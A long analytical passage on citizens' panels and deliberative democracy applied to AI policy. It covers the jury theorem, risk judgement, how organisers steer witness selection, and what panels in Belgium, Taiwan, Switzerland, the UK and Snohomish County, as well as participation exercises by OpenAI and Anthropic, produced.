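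The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sunstein (2000) grants that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and credits their setting and balanced materials. The Colorado result is still a reason to recruit carefully. If most volunteers for a panel on AI are already alarmed by it, and the organisers set no quota for attitudes, the panel could start out like-minded, much as the Boulder groups did.

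A shift to more extreme opinions doesn't always mean that deliberation has failed. In a Finnish experiment, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (*What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, 2017) found that people who moved to the extremes had much the same social, cognitive and emotional profiles as those who became more moderate. If most members of a panel suspect that a dam is unsafe and engineers then show them cracks in it, they should all become more certain.

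### When is a majority likely to be right?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a result in 1785 that people often use to defend group decisions. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and the members judge independently. For an odd number of members *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every *k* from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

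C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

If three members are each right with probability *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. So the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, a little more often than any one member. With 15 members the figure is about 79 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

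By the same arithmetic, if members are more often wrong than right, enlarging the group makes its majority less likely to be right. If each member has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 15 is right only 21 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only 2 per cent. A shared misconception could make members wrong more often than right, and so could a persuasive expert who is mistaken. Ignorance alone would not, because people who guess between two answers are right half the time.

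Members of a lay panel also don't judge independently, since they all hear the same witnesses. Suppose the testimony is sound three times out of four. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right answer when it is sound, and a 30 per cent chance when it is misleading. Each member is then right 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60 per cent of the time, exactly as before. But the majority of a 15-member panel is now right about 73 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 101-member panel about 75 per cent. Adding more members can't raise this above 75 per cent, because the testimony is misleading one time in four, and the majority of a large panel is then almost always wrong. Better witnesses would help, as would several panels that each heard different witnesses.

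Discussion also makes members' judgments less independent, because they persuade one another. Sunstein, in the *New York University Law Review*, compares deliberation with averaging people's separate judgments and notes that institutions rarely use averaging. Averaging keeps the judgments independent, but a member who spots a mistake can't explain it to the others. Organisers could get some of both advantages by having members write down a private answer before they talk.

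Even with these complications, the theorem gives a reason to trust a well-informed panel on a question of fact, such as whether a safety test would detect a particular fault. It is of little use for setting risk tolerance. For example, a panel might have to decide whether to accept a yearly one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research. If there is no independently correct answer, then *p*, the probability that a member gets it right, has no meaning. A vote of 70 to 31 would then show what the members prefer, but the size of the majority would not be evidence that the minority is mistaken.

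One possible reply is that people can be wrong about their own values. Luskin and colleagues assume that everyone has a "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold after unlimited information and thought. Deliberation may well bring people closer to it. But a cautious person and an adventurous one could think forever and still disagree, so the majority would have no single answer to find. Some philosophers believe that such questions have objectively right answers. If so, the theorem could apply in principle, but nobody could check whether the members were right more often than not. The case for letting a lay panel set a risk tolerance must therefore rest mainly on fairness and representation.

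### Very small probabilities and extreme harms

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for lay people and experts alike, because neither group gets any practice at judging them. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, but 50 years without a catastrophe is very weak evidence about whether its yearly chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The chance of getting through those 50 years without one is about 95 per cent at the higher risk and 99.5 per cent at the lower.

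People also find such numbers hard to use once they have them. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them more weight than their probability justifies. A panel could easily treat risks of one in 10,000 and one in a million as much the same. For a disaster that would kill everyone alive, the first risk amounts to roughly 800,000 expected deaths and the second to roughly 8,000.

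Kestin and Soares (2026) show in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that estimates of an extreme risk can move quickly. They surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, and a moderator then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. They asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median response rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

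Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence also rose more than it did among people who knew the subject better. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and an hour with one main speaker is very different from several weekends with a range of experts. But the result is a reason for caution about any panel that hears one vivid case first, since its members may leave with a higher estimate and more confidence in it.

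Comparing these answers with those of specialists doesn't show who is right. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question without the condition about unimpeded development. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, so some must have given far higher figures than most. Kestin and Soares list several reasons why the two sets of answers are hard to compare, including AI's progress between the surveys. The lowest option in their own survey was "under 5 per cent". Someone who thought the chance was one in 30 and someone who thought it was one in a billion would have ticked the same box, though they would probably want very different safety rules.

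When experts calculate a very low risk, the chance that they have made a mistake may be larger than the risk they calculated. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed and the true probability is one in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lay members are unlikely to find the flaw themselves, but they can ask what the analysis leaves out and how often similar analyses have been wrong, and they can decide how cautious to be when the experts don't know.

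## Who controls what the panel hears?

Organisers control most of what the panel hears. They usually set the question, commission the briefing and list the possible witnesses, often before the lottery picks any members. The experts then decide what to present. This gives both groups a lot of influence, because research suggests that the information members receive is pivotal to what they recommend (Drury et al., 2021, *Deliberative Quality and Expertise*).

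### Where steering can happen

The wording of the question can rule out answers. A panel asked how to make a technology fair is unlikely to reply that nobody should build it. The briefing then gives members their first examples of what the technology does, and they may judge later evidence against those examples.

The choice of witnesses, their order and the time each one gets also matter. In *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) describe a 2007 British climate summit at which 152 citizens heard a government speaker for 20 minutes. Speakers from business, trade unions, a consumer body and academia had five minutes each, and nobody put an opposing case.

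Facilitators decide who speaks next and when to end a discussion. During drafting, whoever groups the members' proposals under headings and merges similar ones can change their emphasis or lose a proposal.

Much of this control is unavoidable. Somebody has to find a question that a panel can answer in a few weekends, and if the facilitator never interrupted, the most talkative members would do most of the talking. Necessary choices are often hard to tell from ones that favour a particular answer.

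### The Danish economists and their critics

In May 2003 the Danish Board of Technology held a four-day consensus conference on environmental economics, which puts money values on things such as clean water so that governments can compare a policy's costs and benefits. The subject was already political. The government, which had nearly closed the Board, was promising "more environment for money" and had set up an institute for such analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician well known for disputing environmentalists' claims.

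The Board wanted to avoid a simple argument for or against the method, so it asked about strengths and weaknesses. The briefing began from the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this framing helps explain why the panel gave the method qualified approval, since rejecting a method the government had already adopted would have looked naive, but he does not accuse the Board of bias.

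Nine of the 19 experts were economists by training, and seven of those specialised in the environment. The others included natural and political scientists, an environmental sociologist, and representatives of an ethics council and a conservation group. The panel's own questions separated ethics and culture from the science, so economists mostly handled the technical questions while others talked about values. This made the calculations look neutral, as if politicians could add the values afterwards. The economists also stressed that they agreed on basic principles. One argued that "a number is better than no number", and several blamed the uncertainty in their results on gaps in natural science.

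Blok thought the ethical objections were easy to dismiss as vague. Two critics who understood the technical side did more to weaken the economists' case. One, a natural scientist, argued that the economists' idea of uncertainty was too narrow because it left out dangers nobody had yet thought of. The other, a sociologist who had worked with surveys of the kind economists use to value nature, proposed a discount rate of zero.

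The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate *r*, damage of *D* that occurs *t* years from now counts today as

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

If a factory will cause 100 million kroner of damage in 50 years, the damage counts as about 61 million today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, about 23 million at 3 per cent, and the full 100 million at zero. The choice of rate can decide whether a policy seems worthwhile, and it depends partly on what people today owe to people in the future. Her proposal drew the economists into a debate about the rate, and the panel saw them disagree with one another.

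The panel concluded that the method could be useful if analysts stated their uncertainties publicly, other disciplines helped to design and check the studies, and economists did not settle ethical questions. The Board's project coordinator told Blok that the economists had lost some of the panel members' respect because they seemed unable to listen. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen.

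Blok's case supports the claim that consensus conferences democratise expertise, but only up to a point. Lay people made experts defend their discipline's assumptions, which they rarely have to explain to outsiders. The lay people could do so because the organisers had put rival experts on the list, and those experts pointed the assumptions out. Nobody on the list described themselves as an ecological economist, although Denmark had several. Parts of the sociologist's talk also reappeared almost word for word in the panel's statement. Blok takes this as a sign of her credibility, but it may mean that members had exchanged one authority for another. He had no access to their private discussions, so he could not tell how critically they had examined her claims.

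### Two panels on digital technology

*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) makes a more serious accusation against two recent panels. In 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought together about 140 randomly selected people from across the EU to discuss "virtual worlds", such as the metaverse. In 2024 Belgium assembled 60 Belgians to discuss AI while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that runs citizen participation, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before it helped to organise both.

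Petit and Oleart argue that both panels treated the technology as inevitable. The European Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", and told members in its briefing that the EU was committed to harnessing the technology's potential (European Commission, 2023). The Belgian organisers asked how AI should develop further in Europe, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members could have answered that development should stop, but the questions did not include that option. The organisers also stressed that Europe was behind the United States and China, which made slowing down look like losing.

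The virtual worlds panel saw a three-minute promotional film from the carmaker Renault about its "industrial metaverse", with no warning that it was promotional and no critical reply. In the first session, experts answered members' questions only at the end of the last day, alongside joke answers from an improvisational theatre group. At the final session, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

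The Belgian organisers gave members no opening briefing on AI. Their report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), explains that a formal presentation would have imposed a framework on the discussion. But members still got a framework from the demonstrations they watched of 15 AI applications and from the organisers' list of suggested books and films, which mixed works by Microsoft executives with science fiction such as *Black Mirror*.

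According to Petit and Oleart, the more than 40 experts involved came largely from research, consulting and business, and included no trade union representatives and none of the digital or labour rights campaigners who were then criticising the EU's AI Act. The organisers' own acknowledgements support this, naming 35 speakers and advisers, including two from Microsoft, with none listed as belonging to a union or digital rights group.

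During a session on defence, a member said that speakers had often mentioned AI in the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of it against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted the member and called on someone else, though the expert later briefly acknowledged the point.

Members were critical of AI in the early sessions, and the organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" the mood. Petit and Oleart say that no expert had attacked the technology directly, so the organisers were responding to the members' views rather than correcting a one-sided set of witnesses.

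### Was it citizenwashing?

"Citizenwashing" means creating the impression that an authority or company acts on citizens' behalf, while giving their views no serious chance of changing anything. Petit and Oleart apply the word to both panels, which they say built support for existing EU policies that suited large technology companies. To establish this, they would have to show that the organisers steered the panels, that the steering changed the results, and that the organisers never intended to take the citizens seriously.

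Their evidence of steering is good. They attended every session of both panels and talked to organisers, facilitators and members, so they could record things an official report would probably leave out, such as a moderator interrupting somebody or the organisers finding the members too negative. They did choose which incidents to report, and in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups. But anyone can check much of their evidence, such as the wording of the questions and the list of speakers.

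Petit and Oleart have much weaker evidence that steering changed the results, because no comparable panel heard different speakers. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation, development and jobs, while only one mentioned penalties for companies. Steering might produce this pattern, but many people like investment and jobs without encouragement. Petit and Oleart accept that agreement with official policy is not a problem in itself, but they object here because industry lobbying had shaped the policy.

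The Belgian organisers also gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The organisers present this as proof that panels transform people's attitudes. The change could equally be explained by the organisers choosing speakers favourable to AI, and without a control group nobody can separate the two explanations.

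The panel did more than approve existing policy, however. It called AI monopolies unsustainable and wanted deepfakes treated as high-risk, which the AI Act had not done. Petit and Oleart's summary of its economic proposals, which emphasises private investment and low taxes, barely reflects these positions. The organisers say members chose the themes themselves, and they published some members' reasons for abstaining or voting against.

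Intentions are the hardest part to judge. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens’ Panels* (2023), which Petit co-wrote, draws on interviews with Commission officials. They hoped that the panels would supply new ideas, or at least show whether the Commission's thinking matched citizens' views. They also regarded the panels as a "public diplomacy tool". These motives are mixed, but they are not evidence that the panels were a sham. That earlier review was fairly favourable overall, although it already asked for more independent and diverse experts.

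Accounts of the first panel's influence also conflict. According to *Virtual worlds for everyone*, an article on a website that promotes citizens' assemblies, the panel's recommendations "largely inspired" the Commission's policy paper of July 2023. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission used the recommendations in that paper mainly to support its own arguments. Both accounts can be true when a panel's advice is close to what officials already wanted.

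The organisers of both panels therefore made choices that favoured developing the technology, and the change of speakers for the Belgian panel is hard to defend. But this evidence does not justify calling the panels "citizenwashing".

### Advocates and neutral witnesses

Organisers could invite neutral speakers to avoid tilting a panel, but people involved in past panels have doubted that such speakers were neutral. Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms, held in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014 with 47 members in total. Each jury heard two supporters of wind farms, two opponents and one neutral witness who explained the background. The jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral. One complaint was that nobody was there to cross-examine him. Advocates raised similar doubts about neutral speakers in Oregon,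 where citizens' panels review ballot measures before a public vote.

Labelling a witness neutral can make her bias harder for jurors to notice. When a witness works for a wind energy company, the jurors know what she is likely to favour, and an opponent is there to answer her. A witness presented as neutral may have equally strong opinions, with no opponent to point them out.

Using open advocates as witnesses also has drawbacks. Some of the Scottish witnesses made unsupported claims, and witnesses generally considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' poor. The organisers had asked for slides in advance, but nobody sent any. Still, the project's researchers observed that jurors asked mainly about facts and tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed. The witnesses gave the jurors little credit for this, and one said, "I don't think people exercise a huge amount of thought."

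Finding witnesses was also difficult. The organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses. None of the seven was a woman, and one sat on the board overseeing the project. Neither these juries nor the nine other projects that Roberts and colleagues examined paid witnesses for their time. This probably favours people who have strong views or whose employers will pay them to attend.

### What safeguards can do

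Roberts and colleagues rank methods of choosing witnesses by how much say the panel has. It has least when the body that commissioned it recommends the witnesses, and most when members identify the people they want to hear. But newcomers to a subject often don't know whom to ask, as Danish lay panels found, and may prefer witnesses who share their existing views. South Australia used a sensible compromise for a large jury on nuclear policy in 2016. A group of stakeholders suggested 160 possible witnesses, the jurors added 40 names, and the jurors then chose the witnesses. This method would have made it harder for organisers to replace critical speakers late in the process, but it takes time, and few panels have five or six days.

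Opposing experts are the most useful safeguard if they can challenge each other on technical points. The Danish panel had representatives of ethics and nature, but it learned more from critics who understood the economists' methods. A two-sided debate can still mislead, because equal time can make it look as if half the field holds a fringe view. The Scottish witnesses also thought the format too simple for a subject with more than two positions.

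Disclosing interests takes little effort, and every panel should do it. A sentence explaining that Renault had made the film to promote its own work would have helped members judge it. But disclosure only helps members discount what they hear, and they still don't learn what an absent critic would have said.

Many panels have an oversight committee to check for balance, but its independence depends on who appoints it. *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), the European Commission's final report, says that a committee of experts ensured that panel members received balanced information. The speakers included an investigative journalist and a civil society representative, as well as people from Renault and the consultancy Accenture. But Commission officials and their contractors had chosen the committee, and one of its six members came from the department preparing the policy.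 The committee also helped sort the citizens' draft ideas into categories.

In Belgium, a Microsoft employee sat on the seven-person oversight committee. The committee also had to promote the panel, and it is hard to criticise an event while promoting it. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts et al., 2022) found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers select experts or the people who oversee expert input. A better committee would include known critics of the technology, have no promotional role, and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each witness.

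Minority reports protect members who disagree with the majority's conclusions or with how the organisers ran the panel. One Belgian member abstained on a proposal he agreed with because he felt he'd had very little chance to take part in the debate, and the published report recorded this. A minority report can't make up for evidence that nobody on the panel heard. Recordings of the testimony help more with that because they let outside experts point out errors and omissions, ideally before the panel votes.

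### Why frontier AI is harder

A panel on frontier AI would depend on companies for evidence more than most panels do. The Belgian panel noted that knowledge about AI is concentrated in a few firms. Developers know how they trained a model, which safety tests they ran and what went wrong in them. An outside expert can question a company's conclusions, but may have no way of checking a claim about an unreleased model. Jurors in the Scottish town of Aberfeldy, which already had a wind farm nearby, could compare what witnesses told them with what they had seen, but nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

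Company employees have much of the relevant knowledge, but relying on them alone would let the companies decide which evidence reached the panel. It would be better for them to testify alongside independent specialists who had seen the same test results and internal reports. Companies would have to open their records to these specialists, either voluntarily or by law. If some details were too dangerous to discuss in public, the panel would have to trust a few people who had seen the full evidence, so the choice of those people would matter a great deal.

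Experts also disagree deeply about the size of the danger, as the wide spread of answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers showed. On most subjects, organisers can aim for witnesses who roughly reflect expert opinion, but on frontier AI it is unclear whose opinion should count. Separate surveys of engineers who build the models, academics in other branches of computer science and people who study catastrophic risk could give quite different results. Each group also has a stake in the answer, since the engineers' salaries depend on continued development and some safety organisations raise money by warning about it.

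Having few witnesses makes this worse. Five was the most common number in the projects that Roberts and colleagues compared. If five witnesses are picked at random, a view that one in five experts holds has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of being absent, just as chance can leave a group out of a small lay panel. Organisers can reserve a place for that view, but they then have to decide how common a view must be to get one. For a harm as severe as human extinction, even a view held by one expert in 50 might deserve a hearing.

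A government that wanted a panel's advice on this could make "do not build it" one of the permitted answers. It could also run several panels in parallel, which already reduces the effect of chance, and have people with different views of the danger each choose the witnesses for one panel. If the panels reached similar conclusions, critics would find it harder to blame the choice of witnesses. If the conclusions differed, the government would learn how much they depended on who chose the witnesses.

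## What have citizens' panels on AI concluded, and what followed?

Most citizens' panels on AI have accepted the technology and asked for rules that keep people in charge of it. Authorities and companies have usually welcomed the advice without changing much in response. Taiwan has the best claim to have turned a panel's advice into law, although it had already begun to regulate in the same direction. None of the panels described here was asked to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept.

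The table covers the main panels convened by a public body, a university or a non-profit group.

| Panel | Convener | Members | Time | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, 2023 | Connected by Data, a non-profit group | 12 planned, chosen by lot | About a week | Give a verdict on AI and recommend action | Briefings and talks by members |
| Belgium, 2024 | Foreign ministry | 60, from 1,070 volunteers | Three weekends | Say how AI should develop in Europe | Speeches by Belgian and EU leaders |
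| Taiwan, 2024 | Digital ministry | 447, after 200,000 text messages | One day, online | Discuss online fraud and false information | An anti-fraud law four months later |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL, a technical university | 40, from 177 volunteers | Four days | Choose the main issues and make proposals | Publication; nobody had to reply |
| Snohomish County, US, 2026 | County, with non-profit organisers | 29 or 40, depending on the source | Three weekends | Advise on the county's own use of AI | Council received the report and recognised the work |

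### What the panels asked for

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, received some of the most specific advice. Its council backed a citizens' assembly, called a "civic assembly", after two public broadcasters revealed that local officials had used ChatGPT to answer constituents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes a group that included a police officer in training, a social worker and a retired engineer, each paid $500. They recommended that staff disclose when they use AI to answer an email, that humans always make the final decision, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also wanted an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. One member hoped the board would classify each AI system by risk and work out how to audit it.

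Each recommendation needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace an entire department or class of job, failed with 79 per cent. If there were 29 voters, 23 supported it, and it would have passed with one more vote. A threshold this high makes the successful recommendations hard to dismiss as the wishes of a faction, but it also excludes the questions on which people disagree. The final report therefore listed proposals that had won between 50 and 80 per cent as having "broad support".

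The 79 per cent figure also helps to settle how many people took part. KNKX counted 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for an event about the assembly, gives 40. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reported that the county had planned for about 40. But 31 votes out of 40 would be 77.5 per cent and 32 would be 80, so a vote by all 40 could not have produced 79 per cent. Most likely, 29 people took part and 40 was the target.

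The Swiss assembly had a much broader task. Its members chose five issues, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives their proposals in full. They wanted a national AI strategy, a new federal office to carry it out and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They also proposed a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and a label certifying that a human had created a work. Some of their ideas had little to do with regulating technology, such as more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre so that people would keep meeting in an increasingly automated society.

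Work was also prominent in Belgium, where the panel reduced its conclusions to nine key messages. The first, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should assist people at work, not replace them, and that individuals, companies and unions would all have to adapt. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) puts a global governing body for AI at the top of the British panel's recommendations.

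Three of these four panels asked for a new public institution, at county, national or global level. This is a reasonable response to a technology that changes faster than a panel can meet. People who disagree about AI can also support it, because creating an institution postpones the decision about what to forbid. In Snohomish County, members who wanted the county to stop using AI and members who wanted it to use more could both vote for an oversight board, each expecting the board to agree with them.

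### Did learning about AI make people like it more?

Members in Switzerland, like those in Belgium, ended with a more favourable view of AI than they started with. The shift was statistically significant in the Swiss exit survey, which 39 of the 40 members completed. Like the Belgian questionnaire, the survey had no control group, so it can't show whether members feared AI less because they understood it better or because they had heard mainly from people who thought well of it, as Petit and Oleart argued about Belgium.

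The host of the Swiss assembly had a stake in the subject. The assembly met at the EPFL AI Center, which helped pay for it. The centre's Marcel Salathé gave the introductory talk on the first day, spoke again on the second and is listed among the organisers. The other speakers named in the report are two members of parliament and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss organisation concerned with science and technology in politics. Members recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient.

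This doesn't prove that anyone steered them. In a survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, while 10 per cent trusted technology companies. Members also rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But that rating mostly measures whether the hosts seemed fair, and members couldn't rate the arguments of critics they hadn't heard. A university that wants a panel's advice on AI could easily let somebody else choose the speakers.

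The organisers also missed a chance to balance the panel by opinion. They sent 7,000 letters, received 734 completed questionnaires and found 177 people willing to attend, or 2.5 per cent of those invited. The questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, and very negative views were more common than very positive ones. But the report mentions no target for attitudes to AI in the second draw, only for traits such as age, sex, education and political position. The draw corrected some other imbalances. University-educated people made up 49 per cent of the volunteers but 38 per cent of the final group. Those furthest to the political right remained slightly underrepresented, at 8 per cent of the panel compared with 11 per cent of survey respondents.

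In Snohomish County, members' views of AI shifted in both directions. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived hoping to help the county get the most out of AI, said he now gave more weight to its social effects. Hillary Moralez, who described herself as a bit of a Luddite, came to see its value for services such as translation. These are only two people's accounts, but they suggest that members learned from one another as well as from the speakers.

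### What public authorities did with the advice

The UK panel had the least formal connection to government. No official had asked for its recommendations, so none had to respond to them. In November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit, and civil society groups organised public events around it called the AI Fringe. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) explains that the panel would attend and discuss these events, then make recommendations to government, industry, academia and civil society. Its members followed the summit itself only through updates.

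Two weeks later, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) noted that an environmental group had mentioned the panel in an event write-up, and asked readers to send in other examples. By February 2024, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), two members had spoken at an industry summit on digital ethics and the organisers had published a policy brief on what they had learned. The panel thus got some attention from people already working on AI policy, and its members were heard in places where the public rarely speaks, but neither of these is a change in policy.

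The Belgian panel had government backing and a better chance of being heard. The Belgian Foreign Ministry sent 16,200 invitations, and 1,070 people agreed to take part, an acceptance rate of 6.6 per cent, which is somewhat above the median for such panels. The 60 members presented their conclusions on 25 May 2024. The ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues* quotes the prime minister telling them that it was now up to politicians to continue the work. It also quotes a vice-president of the European Commission, who praised a vision that could "inspire all levels of governance". It includes no promise to adopt any particular proposal.

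The panel's presentation came too late to influence the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, because EU governments had given it final approval four days earlier, on 21 May. A notice from the Press Club in Brussels acknowledged that there was still some gap between the Act and citizens' concerns, especially about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. A panel that reported a year earlier could have put those concerns to the people negotiating the law. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as informing the Commission's AI strategy for its next term. That gave officials a broad document to draw on and no deadline for replying.

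The Swiss organisers secured no commitment from any authority. They describe the 20 proposals as a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection, and say the next steps are to publicise them and look for ways to bring them into later debates. That suits a university that wants to inform people, but it is a weak arrangement for members who addressed half of their work to policymakers and said in their preamble that politicians should act "without delay".

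Snohomish County made the firmest promise to its assembly. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the council agreed beforehand to receive the proposals officially and respond to them. The council can also act on much of what the assembly discussed, because it can make rules for the county's own emails, contracts and data. Neither the Belgian government nor EPFL could carry out most of its panel's advice alone.

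Even so, the promise was to respond to the recommendations, not to adopt them. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that Councilmember Jared Mead expected the council would probably be unable to pass everything. Mead also said it would be a disappointment if the council simply filed the recommendations away. The members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and within a week The Herald had published *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026). Recognition doesn't commit the council to act, so a better test will be whether the county tells residents when AI wrote the reply to their emails.

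The recommendations may be harder to carry out because no county employee spoke to the assembly. Councilmember Nate Nehring had suggested sending IT staff, but the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Members therefore wrote rules for a workforce they could not question, and several said so at the time. The assembly would have stayed independent enough if staff had answered questions and then left the room.

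Ireland, which has used citizens' assemblies more than most countries, has so far looked at AI on a smaller scale. In 2024 IPPOSI, which brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, ran a citizens' jury of 24 people on AI in health care. A parliamentary committee has since called for a national assembly on AI as a whole. The committee can only recommend one, since in Ireland the government has proposed national assemblies and parliament has approved them.

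### Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

The strongest example of a panel on AI influencing a law is from Taiwan. By early 2024, fraudsters were using deepfakes of celebrities to advertise false investments on social media. The Ministry of Digital Affairs sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people, and 447 of them met online in small groups on 23 March to discuss how to protect the integrity of information. A platform developed at Stanford University moderated the video discussions automatically, so the ministry did not need dozens of trained facilitators.

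In July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to take down fraudulent ones quickly after notification. Platforms that failed to do so could share liability for victims' losses. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the deliberation, has often presented the law as a result of the participants' proposals. Four months from deliberation to law is very fast, and the law's content matches ideas that participants supported.

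But Taiwan had begun to regulate such advertisements before the participants met. A 2023 amendment to its law on investment services made platforms answerable for fraudulent investment advertisements and included shared liability. Online scams were also a major political issue, and the ministry held the deliberation to find measures against them. So the participants did not originate the central idea, and the government would probably have passed some kind of anti-fraud law without them.

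The deliberation could plausibly have changed the law's breadth and its chances of passing. Rules for advertising in general go considerably further than rules for investment advertisements, and the platforms had reasons to object. A minister who can point to hundreds of randomly chosen citizens who support strict rules is in a stronger position to answer them. To show that the deliberation did change the law, a researcher would need the ministry's drafts from before and after 23 March. The case resembles the Danish parliament's 1987 decision on research with animals, when a panel also gave a sympathetic majority something specific to support at the right moment.

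The subject also helped, because most people in Taiwan had seen scam advertisements, almost nobody defended them, and the government could act through an ordinary domestic law. Few questions about frontier AI have any of these advantages.

### What the AI companies did

AI companies have paid for or taken part in several exercises with more participants than the public panels had. Most involved much less deliberation, and in all of them the company decided what to do with the results.

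In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, ran the exercise closest to the subject of risk. It asked 1,000 Americans what they most wanted to ensure as companies tried to make AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would join a discussion with participants and respond to the findings. Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could add statements of their own. Each statement's score was based on how often it won (Collective Intelligence Project, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023).

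The highest score, 67, went to a participant's statement that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A call for sufficient regulation came second, with 66. A proposal to get rid of regulations and let the technology run wild scored lowest, with 20. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but participants wrote all of the top five. That is a good argument for letting people add their own statements, since a survey with fixed options would have missed what they cared about most.

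The participants received no briefing and heard no experts, and only six of them later talked to OpenAI, so the result is closer to an opinion survey than to a mini-public's verdict. One of the six compared her growing dependence on ChatGPT with how satellite navigation had changed people's sense of direction. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies develop tests for overreliance, monitor their products' effects after release and share data on how people use them.

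In its written response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation. It listed projects already under way, such as its network of outside testers, and expressed support for research in line with the recommendations. OpenAI had kept its modest promise, but it gave no date for a new test and did not say that the exercise had changed any decision.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the experiments to be binding. In January 2024 it announced a team to build on them. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should respond in difficult cases, and compared their views with the Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour. It revised some passages and rejected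 other changes that the comparison suggested. Participants thus influenced an important document, but they gave their judgments individually, and OpenAI's staff decided which disagreements deserved a revision.

In 2023, Anthropic trained a small model on principles drawn from public input. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project and used Polis, an online tool on which people submit statements and vote on one another's. About 1,000 Americans took part. Anthropic turned the statements with wide support into a "public constitution", a list of principles for the model to follow. It trained another small model on a list written by its own staff, which overlapped with the public's list by about half. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

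This experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, showed that public input could change a model's behaviour without making the model less capable. It had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long new constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic said it had received feedback on the document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not report using a representative public panel.

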